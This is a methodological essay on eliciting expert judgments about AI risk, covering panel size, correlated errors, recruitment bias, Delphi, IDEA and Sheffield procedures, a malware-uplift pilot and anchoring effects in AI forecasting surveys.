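Published advice on panel size varies, and much of it reflects cost and convenience. According to *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), common protocols recommend 4 to 10 experts because larger groups are hard to manage, and one analysis found diminishing benefits beyond 12. The same review found that few studies justify the number of experts they use. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) gives 15 to 20 as common for Delphi panels and notes that there is no agreement on the best size. More than half of the articles covered in *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of methods for combining forecasts, used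 fewer than 10 experts.

A small panel is often enough to estimate a field's average opinion. In *Comparing electricity generation technologies based on multiple criteria scores* (2021), 20 people scored power sources, and the mean had usually reached its final value after about five of them. If opinions in a field average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five randomly chosen experts will typically be within about 4.5 points of the field's average. With 20 experts, it will typically be within about 2.2 points, so quadrupling the panel only halves the error.

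Measuring the spread of expert opinion takes more raters than estimating its center. With five raters, an estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about a third, so a field with a spread of 10 points could easily look like one with 7 or 13. The range from lowest to highest answer also tends to widen as raters are added, and small panels easily miss minority views. If one expert in ten thinks that a model is far more dangerous than the others believe, a random panel of five will include no such expert 59% of the time. That falls to 21% for a panel of 15 and below 1% for a panel of 50. A panel of 5 to 15 can therefore support a central estimate and collect the main arguments, but it is too small to show how divided a field is or how virologists' views differ from those of computer scientists.

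A single odd answer also has a large effect on a small panel's average. For the easiest puzzle in the malware exercise, the seven first estimates average 35%, or 28% without the panellist who said 75%. That difference is about as large as the uplift the exercise was trying to measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes similar answers from an expert who apparently ignored the baseline and gave a number three times lower, and from another who gave identical estimates for easy and hard tasks. With so few raters, the organiser should ask about every such answer before using it.

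### Raters who make the same mistake

These calculations assume that raters make their errors independently, but experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences do not. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the two extremes. If *N* equally good experts err independently, the expected squared error of their average is 1/*N* of a single expert's. If their errors are identical, averaging does not reduce the error at all.

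Suppose that raters' errors are partly shared and each rater is typically off by 10 points, for a squared error of 100. Of this, 30 comes from something all the raters share, such as faith in a misleading benchmark, and 70 is each rater's own, so the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Averaging five raters cuts the individual part to 14 but leaves the shared 30, for a total of 44. Since 100 divided by 44 is about 2.3, the average of the five raters is about as accurate as the average of 2.3 independent ones. In general, the average of *n* raters whose errors have a correlation of *r* is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent raters.

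| Raters on the panel | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.3 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the errors of raters from the same community have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of any size from that community is at most as accurate as 3.3 independent raters. Ten raters, five from each of two communities whose shared errors are unrelated, are equivalent to 4.5 independent raters. Real communities overlap, so the gain will be smaller, but a few raters from a second community will usually add more than many from the first. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI panels, since measuring it requires questions with known answers.

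### Who says yes

The people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about catastrophic risks from AI, were 14% of the experts Murphy and colleagues invited and 28% of those who responded. Staff of leading AI companies were 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. When the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups, the overall results barely changed. This suggests that imbalances in the characteristics they measured had little effect on the results, but weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as how worried a person already was.

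Secrecy agreements probably explain part of the shortage of company staff. The OECD found that computer scientists in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy, and suspected they would need more money than it had offered. A panel on an unreleased model may therefore be missing the people who have used it, unless the company lets them speak.

Open calls may attract people who are more worried about AI risk than their peers, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge of their own survey. They invited 826 people directly or through referrals, of whom 163 completed the survey. The remaining 109 or so panellists came through a public form or professional networks. Their selection could affect the main result, in which the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years.

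Referrals make it easier to find qualified people but tend to draw them from one circle. In an early survey of AI experts, reissued as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), respondents estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90% among people from a conference on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the most-cited AI authors. Either group alone would have looked like a panel of experts. An organiser who relies on referrals can limit this problem by starting with several people who disagree and capping the number of names each may suggest.

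### What to disclose

Readers can judge a panel only if they know who was on it. Murray and colleagues list nine of their participants by name and employer, with their permission, and publish the individual estimates without names. One listed participant was also an author of the paper, but readers cannot tell whether that person's estimates were used. Separating names from estimates lets people answer frankly, although in a panel of five a colleague may recognise someone's reasoning. Raters who cannot be named can still be described by field and type of employer.

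The organiser should also report the payment, how it was calculated and who funded the exercise. Murray and colleagues paid USD 200 to participants who could accept it. Murphy and colleagues reward accuracy with a scoring rule under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, but this works only for questions that will have an answer. One of their funders was Open Philanthropy, a major backer of effective altruist causes. Saeri and colleagues had funding from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the study's design but did not influence the analysis. Panels that grade companies, such as the one behind the AI Safety Index, should also list members' past jobs, grants and shareholdings.

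Refusals are the easiest recruitment detail to leave out of a report. Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, seven answered every question and five ended up in the results. An organiser should publish these numbers separately for each type of rater, along with any reasons people gave for declining. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a panel has no company employees because none were invited or because all of them declined.

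## Running the rounds: private estimates, discussion, revision

The organiser must decide how much raters learn about each other's answers, and when. Raters who never hear from each other can't correct each other's misreadings, but if they talk too early, they may follow the most senior or most confident person, and nobody can later find out what they would have said alone. The main procedures therefore all start with private answers, but they differ in what happens next.

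### Surveys and Delphi

A one-shot survey stops after the private answers, and the organiser averages them. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, describe a careful version that the UK's Medical Research Council developed for decisions about medical treatments. Each expert answers individually, and the analyst weights all answers equally. Soares and colleagues suggest it when time is short, such as when a committee must decide in a single meeting. A survey is also the easiest way to question hundreds of people, or the same people every month. But if someone misreads the question, their mistaken answer is averaged with the rest.

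Delphi adds further rounds. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classic procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Ask the panellists which issues matter, and turn their replies into a questionnaire. Most studies skip this step and write the questions themselves.
2. Collect an anonymous estimate from each panellist.
3. Send everyone a summary, usually the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Ask panellists outside that range to explain their answers in writing.
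4. Let everyone revise privately.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the answers stop moving much, then take the average or median of the last round.

In the studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed, Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in one. It was more accurate than the average of separate private answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. However, many of the studies used students and simplified versions of the procedure. In some experiments, people who answered again without seeing anyone else's estimates did at least as well as people who received feedback.

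The kind of feedback may explain this. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants the group's averages, some the other participants' reasons, and some nothing. Those who saw reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. An organiser should therefore circulate everyone's reasons along with the numbers, including those of people in the middle, who may agree on a figure for different reasons.

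Few studies have examined how many rounds to run. One found that quality rose up to the fourth round, and another found that accuracy peaked at the third and then fell. Rowe and Wright recommend three. Panellists tend to drop out after each round, so extra rounds can do more harm than good.

### IDEA and its four-part question

IDEA puts a single discussion between two private estimates. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain how to run it remotely:

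1. Hold an introductory call to explain the purpose and go through the wording of the questions.
2. Give the panellists about two weeks to answer alone. They may consult anyone except each other.
3. Check odd entries with the people who made them. Then plot all the answers to each question on one graph, under code names.
4. Hold a discussion by call, e-mail or workshop, in which a facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low.
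5. Collect a second private answer from everyone and average the results.

The discussion is for clarifying the wording, sharing evidence and testing arguments, and participants don't have to agree on a number. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a study of AI, national security and human performance enhancement, followed this rule with 33 participants, who tried to agree on what technical terms meant but not on their scores, which stayed anonymous in both rounds.

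Hemming and colleagues give an example from the Great Barrier Reef, where a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. All but one of the experts answered 0.50 or less, and the remaining answer raised the average to 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The discussion helped, but taking the median of the original answers would also have removed most of the error.

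It is less clear whether talking works better than exchanging written reasons. Rowe and Wright list six comparisons between Delphi and a similar procedure in which people estimate, talk and estimate again. Talking did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and the other three found no notable difference. Hemming and colleagues cite later work in which adding a discussion to Delphi improved accuracy. Raters often interpret AI questions differently, so it helps that in a conversation they can ask what a colleague had in mind.

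IDEA also has its own way of asking for a quantity. The rater gives four answers, in this order:

- the lowest value that seems realistic
- the highest value that seems realistic
- a best guess
- how sure the rater is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth falls within those two limits

Raters give the extremes first so that they think about how things could turn out differently before they settle on a best guess. They choose their own confidence level because people are bad at producing a range that matches a specified one. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked participants in a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport, a trip of about 33 minutes in normal traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was one small sample, but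 it suggests that people asked for a 95% limit just give a number that feels safe.

Ranges with different confidence levels are hard to compare, so the organiser rescales them. Suppose the question is how many of 100 criminal groups would succeed in creating malware with a certain model. A rater answers 20 at the lowest, 50 at the highest and 35 as a best guess, with 60% confidence. To turn this into an 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. Each distance is 15, and it becomes 20, so the new range is 15 to 55. In general, with best guess *B*, lowest value *L*, highest value *U*, stated confidence *C* and target confidence *S*:

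- new lower end = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*
- new upper end = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

If an end falls outside the possible values, for example below zero groups, the organiser moves it to the nearest possible one.

This calculation is a convenience without deep theory behind it. If the rater's beliefs followed a bell curve, the 80% range would be about 12 to 58, which is close enough to the formula's range. At 95%, however, the formula gives 11 to 59 and the bell curve gives roughly 0 to 70. The rescaled ranges are therefore good enough for a graph to start a discussion, but a poor basis for claims about extreme outcomes. Panellists should see their own rescaled range and correct it in the second round if it does not match what they believe.

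For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question and ask only for the rater's lowest, highest and best estimates of it. Otherwise raters would have to say how confident they are about their own confidence, which few people can do sensibly.

### The Sheffield method

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield method, also called SHELF, at the University of Sheffield. It ends with one probability distribution that the whole group accepts. The steps are:

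1. Recruit four to eight experts who will listen to each other, and collect the relevant evidence in a dossier.
2. Train the experts with a practice question.
3. Ask each expert to write down privately a range that the true value would be very surprising to fall outside. Then ask for a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and for the two values that split each half into equally likely parts.
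4. Reveal the answers and have the experts explain them, with reference to the dossier.
5. Ask the group what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the answers and hearing the discussion.
6. Fit a probability curve to the group's answer and let the experts correct it.

The imaginary observer lets experts who still disagree accept a shared description of what a neutral listener would think, while keeping their own opinions. O'Hagan, one of the method's inventors, reports that in his experience groups have never failed to agree on such a description. This shows that groups can agree, but not that what they agree on is right.

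In July 2014 O'Hagan ran such a workshop for a British government project on the demand for health services in 2035. Five experts spent the morning on training, a practice question and the dossier. In the afternoon they estimated how much the rate of long-term illness would change among people aged 85 and over. The group gave a 20% chance to a rise of more than 4%, although four of the five had privately given it at least 25%. O'Hagan says the experts had reasons for the lower figure, but the written record omits them, and he concedes that a reader will wonder whether the result is defensible. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final range artificially narrow.

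A good facilitator can reduce this danger, for instance by asking why the group is more certain than its members were. O'Hagan considers the facilitator's skill as important as the experts' knowledge. But the SHELF website says that an untrained person who carefully follows its documents should be able to run a competent session. For a subject as contentious as AI risk, an organiser should probably pay for an experienced facilitator.

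### Which procedure to use

O'Hagan thinks it is impossible to say which procedure is most accurate. To find out, researchers would have to assign many real experts at random to different procedures, on questions whose answers later became known, and nobody has done this on an adequate scale. The choice therefore depends on practical needs.

| Procedure | Contact between raters | Suits | Main drawback |
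|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot survey | None | Very large panels, or an answer needed quickly | Misreadings stay in the average |
| Delphi | Anonymous and in writing | Raters who can't meet, or who would defer to a senior colleague | Takes weeks, and people drop out |
| IDEA | One discussion between two private answers | Questions that raters may interpret differently, and cases where disagreement matters | Needs a facilitator and two answers to every question |
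| Sheffield | A long discussion and a joint answer | One important quantity that needs a single distribution | Takes most of a day and can hide disagreement |

IDEA or Delphi will usually suit AI ratings better than the Sheffield method, because the people commissioning the ratings often need to know how much experts disagree. Soares and colleagues similarly advise against consensus methods when the aim is to decide which further research to fund.

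The procedures also differ on when experts should see the background evidence. Hemming and colleagues hand it out after the first round, so that experts begin with their own reasoning and don't fix on a number in the evidence. O'Hagan wants experts to have it from the start, because people otherwise rely on whatever they remember most easily. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, also send it out before the session. An organiser could send the facts that define the question beforehand and keep other people's estimates of the answer until after the first round.

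### The malware pilot

The malware exercise that Murray and colleagues ran for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, is a good example because their March 2025 report includes every estimate. Of the eleven experts who accepted, two could not attend and two left after the first hour. The researchers also excluded the two who had misread the question, leaving five in the analysis.

The panel met online for two hours in two groups, A and B, because people in groups of more than five tend not to get a proper hearing. Experts from the same organisation went into different groups, and each group included people from the public and private sectors. Everyone received the 25% baseline. The experts then considered five hacking puzzles from Cybench, in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, they estimated the chance that the criminals would create the malware if that was the hardest puzzle the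 criminals' model could solve.

Each puzzle took 15 minutes. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and enter an estimate with a short reason, five minutes to look at the others' answers and discuss them, and two and a half minutes to revise. The pilot followed IDEA's order of steps but asked for a single percentage instead of a range.

The table shows each group's average before and after discussion. It includes only the five experts who gave estimates for all five puzzles, three in group A and two in group B.

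| Puzzle | Time of fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Gap between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find what is hidden in a malicious script | 7 minutes | 30.7% → 28.0% | 25.3% → 25.5% | 5.4 → 2.5 |
| Exploit a memory flaw in a network program | 42 minutes | 44.0% → 41.7% | 28.5% → 27.5% | 15.5 → 14.2 |
| Get round a filter on Python commands | 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0% → 39.0% | 30.0% → 30.0% | 10.0 → 9.0 |
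| Escape from a restricted Python environment | 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7% → 58.3% | 33.5% → 33.0% | 18.2 → 25.3 |
| Get past a web application's firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0% → 71.7% | 37.5% → 38.0% | 32.5 → 33.7 |

The leading models of late 2024 fall between the first two rows. Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to the estimates to get the 30–35% for those models. For a model that could solve the whole benchmark, which none could at the time, they give 40–65%.

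The 40–65% range mostly reflects the gap between the two groups, though it could be mistaken for the ordinary uncertainty of a panel. For the hardest puzzle, the five final answers were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%, so no expert's answer fell inside the range.

The groups disagreed mainly about how much a model that could solve the puzzles would help criminals, and much less about the puzzles. One expert in group B wrote that they could not have solved the fourth puzzle within four hours, but still put the criminals' chance at only 35%. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. It also thought the harder puzzles came close to real malware work. Group B replied, in effect, that isolated puzzles are a poor guide to real malware work and that few people know how to use a model effectively.

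### What discussion did to the two groups

On the fourth puzzle, group A's three experts answered 55%, 40% and 60% before discussion and 60%, 55% and 60% after it. Group B's answers went from 35% and 32% to 33% and 33%. The answers within each group moved closer together, while the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to about 25.

If Murray and colleagues had run only group A, they would have reported close agreement near 58%, and with only group B they would have reported perfect agreement at 33%. Agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence that a panel has found the right answer, because different people given the same information may agree on something else. Delphi panels also tend to converge from round to round, whether or not they are getting more accurate.

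The pilot is too small to show that discussion generally widens the gap between groups, and on the first three puzzles the gap shrank slightly. Three quarters of group A's rise on the fourth came from one expert, who moved from 40% to 55%. This expert may have heard a good argument, or may have given way to two colleagues who had both started higher. The revised estimate would look the same in either case, so an organiser should ask for a written reason with the revised estimate as well as the first. The pilot's table gives reasons only for the first estimates.

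The "private" first estimates were also less independent than they look, because by the fourth puzzle the experts had already discussed three others and the arguments carried over. Before giving a first estimate for the fifth puzzle, one expert in group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about the task's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network. The earlier discussions may have caused some of the 18-point gap before the fourth discussion. Some of it would have appeared anyway, since people who believe that puzzle skills transfer to real attacks will raise their estimates faster as the puzzles get harder.

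An organiser can collect first estimates for all the questions before any discussion starts, as the remote version of IDEA does. The panel should go through the wording and a practice question beforehand, because otherwise a misreading will spoil a whole set of answers instead of one.

Mixing the groups by employer and sector did not mix them by opinion. The organiser can use the first estimates and reasons to put people who expect a large effect and people who expect a small one in each group. It is still worth keeping two groups, because comparing their answers helps show how much the result depends on who took part.

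The pilot would have benefited from a final joint session in which the groups heard each other's arguments. Their two positions are compatible, because criminals with weak technical skills may have the most to gain from a capable model and also be the least able to use it well. If the groups had met, they might have asked separately how many criminal groups could run such a model effectively and how much it would help those that could. Fifteen minutes on that point, followed by a third private estimate for all five puzzles, would have added perhaps half an hour. An organiser who adds this session should publish all three sets of estimates by group, so that readers can see whether it changed people's minds or only tired them into agreeing.

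The experts also spent time asking what defences the target had, how good the criminals were at using models and how long they had to succeed. Five minutes is too short to settle these questions and weigh the arguments. Jiang and colleagues found that 15 minutes was enough for doctors to discuss two quantities in their own field.

### Tired raters and missing revisions

Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, but full risk models need many times more. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which describes SaferAI's later and more elaborate procedure, uses the four-part question for models that often contain tens of quantities, each estimated at about five levels of AI ability. A model with 20 quantities needs 100 questions, or 400 numbers, in each of two rounds. At 20 questions a day, one round would take a working week.

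SaferAI therefore lets its experts complete both rounds in their own time, and it leaves out steps whose chance of success is already above 85% without AI, where a model can add little. Even so, a single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. Discussions by e-mail or web forum also often hold people's attention less well than live ones and can leave points unresolved. Jiang and colleagues prefer live video sessions and offered their experts a choice of three dates, with a varied group at each. Recruiting more people and dividing the questions among several panels can reduce each expert's workload, though specialists in both AI and a field of harm are scarce. Often the best solution is to ask only the questions that affect the decision most.

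A discussion improves the recorded result only if people then change their answers. The OECD's experts described changes in meetings but never entered them. The pilot avoided this by setting aside time for revision before the next puzzle. In a remote exercise, the organiser can send everyone their first answer and ask them to confirm or replace it, giving a reason either way. The organiser can then distinguish experts who heard the arguments and were not persuaded from those who never revisited their answers.

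Some people will not return the second form. Hemming and colleagues leave them out of the final average, which is reasonable, since their answers do not take the discussion into account. But if most of them disagreed with the rest of the panel, leaving them out will shift the average and make the panel look more united than it was. The organiser should publish these people's first answers separately.

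## Anchoring and other effects of how the question is put

Having raters make their first estimates privately keeps them from influencing each other, but numbers in the question can still influence them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even a meaningless number can strongly affect estimates. They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants watched it stop, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

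Nobody spins a wheel before asking about AI, but numbers reach the raters in at least five other ways:

- a baseline that the organiser supplies, such as the 25% in the malware pilot
- earlier published estimates in the briefing
- the rater's own answers to previous items, so that their order matters
- the numbers in the answer options, such as percentages, years or ranges
- the group average shown between rounds

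Most of these numbers, unlike the number from the wheel, carry some information. The organiser therefore has to find out how much they influence the answers and whether that influence is justified.

### Percentages and odds

The most extreme example involving AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to human survival and asked the public some of the same questions. The public's median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause.

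The institute then asked the same people again, this time showing them about ten events of known probability, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected deaths from extinction are 160 million at a 2% chance and about 270 at a 1 in 30 million chance.

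The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, says that when it removed the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only "very unlikely". Percentages can have the same problem. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was optimistic about AI yet put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

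By the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. A staff member expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to reasoning with probabilities. Katja Grace, who leads a long-running series of surveys of AI researchers, doubts that the public's reaction undermines the researchers' answers. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who believes in a 0.0001% chance but wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. However, members of the public gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and then moved to 1 in 15 million. Grace's better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not. This is not conclusive, since people who worry about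 AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The effect is probably smaller among researchers, but even an effect a hundred times smaller would matter.

Karger suggests choosing a format by testing the options on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others. An organiser who needs a probability below about 1% should run a small test like this first.

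### Answer options that end too soon

Fixed answer options cause a similar problem. One question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked which scenario would best match events. In the discussion of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critic argues that even the "slow" scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Panellists who expected less had no lower option, and may have concluded from the list that their view was eccentric.

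Different scenarios would not have fixed another problem with the same question. It asked what percentage of panellists would pick each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would appear to give rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute revised its report after the criticism.

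Asking people to choose from a set of ranges may also influence their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a question about AI-caused extinction or permanent disempowerment by ticking a range. The median answer was 40–60%, whereas AI researchers who typed their own numbers in 2023 had a median of 5%. Most of this gap could come from who chose to attend, so the comparison can't show how much the ranges affected the answers.

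The numbers in a rubric can also affect ratings. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths or more than USD 100 billion in losses. These thresholds may not be equally severe, so an expert thinking of money may be quicker to rate a harm as catastrophic than one thinking of deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to such thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line they use for comparison.

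### The list of earlier estimates

The briefing for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Four of them were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' final median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and one critic suspected they had been afraid to stray far from 5%, the most common number on the list. A participant whose own estimate was 22% thought the list had also discouraged higher estimates, because its 5–10% estimates looked like the pessimists' position and few people wanted to seem more extreme.

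The first-round forecasts, which participants gave privately, are only partly reassuring. The AI experts began at 6% and finished at 3%, while the superforecasters began at 0.5% and finished at 0.38%. The superforecasters had the same briefing but started at a tenth of its most common figure, so the list did not determine people's answers. It may still have pulled the experts toward its figures, since keeping forecasts private doesn't prevent anchoring on a number that everyone has already read.

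The experts might also have given estimates near 5% without seeing any list. According to the tournament report, 42% of them had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and several of the listed estimates came from the same movement. The experts and the list may have drawn on the same sources. The institute could have tested whether the list affected the answers by leaving it out of the briefing for a random half of the participants.

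### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's surveys, assigns different versions of its questions at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question was about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the researchers gave the chance of this happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

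Both versions of the question are about the same beliefs, but in 2023 the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away (about 2057) in the fixed-years group and 17 years away (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities group. Fixed years had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published forecast for 2023, a 50% chance by 2047, averages curves fitted to both groups' answers.

Tversky and Kahneman had compared the two formats in 1974. They asked one group to set limits for 24 quantities, such as the flying distance from New Delhi to Beijing, so that the true value had only a 10% chance of lying beyond each limit. They then showed the typical limits to another group and asked for the odds that the true value lay within each one. If the formats were equivalent, the second group would have given odds of about 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who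 name a limit start from their best guess and don't move far enough away, while people who name a probability start near 50-50 or are drawn to the value in the question.

The true values fell outside the limits about a quarter of the time. The people who named the limits had allowed for only 10%, so they were overconfident. The people who named probabilities gave an average of 34%, which was too cautious but closer. This is a reason to check raters' ranges by also asking for the probability of a definite event, such as at least 80 of the 100 shops' books passing inspection. The gap between the two groups also explains why the two formats can disagree about AI, but not why asking about fixed years produces later dates.

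### All tasks and all occupations

An even larger gap appears between two ways of describing full automation. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and others when they could do so in every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close. These are the years with a 50% chance, as the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives them:

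| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They had also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, such as judge or priest, and estimated its date. To be consistent, their date for all occupations could not be earlier than their date for that job.

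This explanation is plausible, and AI Impacts could test it by asking a random group about all occupations without the preceding questions. Until someone does, it is better to quote both dates than either one alone, because the choice of question moves the forecast by 69 years, about five times as much as the progress in AI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys did.

Other changes to the wording mattered much less. AI Impacts asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three versions. The median was 5% when the question gave "future AI advances" as the cause, 5% when it also set a limit of 100 years, and 10% when it gave human inability to control AI as the cause. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The shares of respondents who gave at least 10% were close, though, at 47% for the broad question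 and 51% for the one about control. People answer in round numbers, so this small difference was enough to double the median. In another question, AI Impacts showed half of the respondents an extra example of AI safety research, which did not change the answers.

AI Impacts has kept using several versions of its questions, including in its next survey, in 2024, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, likewise gave each respondent either fixed dates or fixed probabilities.

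### When a reference figure is evidence

An organiser could avoid many of these effects by removing every number from the briefing, but some of the numbers are the best evidence available. Without the 25% baseline in the malware pilot, each expert would have had to guess how often criminals succeed without AI. Their guesses could easily have differed by 20 points or more, which would have hidden an uplift of 5 to 10 points.

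A baseline helps only if everyone reads it the same way. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes panels of language models that estimated the average ransom in a cyberattack. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those victims paid USD 550,000 on average. A rater could start from USD 550,000 or from the average over all victims, about USD 165,000 (30% of USD 550,000). Four of the five raters in each panel started from the lower figure. After the researchers clarified the wording, none did. Human panels may react differently, but they would face the same ambiguity.

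*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) offers a way to separate use of evidence from anchoring. Each model sees a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. In some trials the number supposedly comes from a random-number generator, and in others from a reliable reference source. The researchers then calculate an index for each kind of source:

index = ln(estimate after the high number ÷ estimate after the low number) ÷ ln(high number ÷ low number)

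An index of 0 means that the number shown to raters had no effect on their estimates, and 1 means that the estimates moved in full proportion to it. The index for the wheel of fortune is about 0.31, although it should be 0 because the wheel's numbers are random. Subtracting the index for random numbers from the index for reliable ones measures how well a rater tells the two apart.

An organiser can use the same formula with two genuine baselines. Suppose that published studies put criminals' success rate without AI at 20% and 30%, and the organiser gives each figure to half of the panel. If the average estimates with AI are 26% and 36%, the index is 0.8. This is not necessarily a bias, since an expert who thinks that a model makes success 1.3 times as likely should give an estimate proportional to the baseline. But the result depends heavily on a number the experts did not produce, so the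 organiser should probably spend more effort on checking the baseline than on recruiting another expert. If the organiser also asks experts how many times as likely success becomes, readers can update the final probability when a better baseline appears.

### After a striking model release

A famous new product can also act like an anchor. The date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while ChatGPT became famous. Grace and colleagues invited researchers from more conferences in 2023, but those from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to the full sample's, so the change in sample does not explain the jump.

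The forecasts for specific abilities moved far less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date came forward by one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Excitement about ChatGPT could explain this pattern if it changed people's general impression of AI more than their view of any particular ability. But ChatGPT was also new evidence about how general AI systems could become, which is the subject of the broad question.

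Correcting forecasts for raters' excitement about a recent release could easily make them worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. An organiser who has to collect ratings just after a major release should therefore keep the answers, ask raters which observed ability changed their minds, and repeat a few questions some months later.

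### Countermeasures and what they cost

| Source of the number | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied baseline | Ask for an estimate without it and then with it, or give random groups different published baselines | More questions, or fewer raters per version |
| Earlier estimates in the briefing | Show them only after the private first round | Some raters know them already, and the rest start with less evidence |
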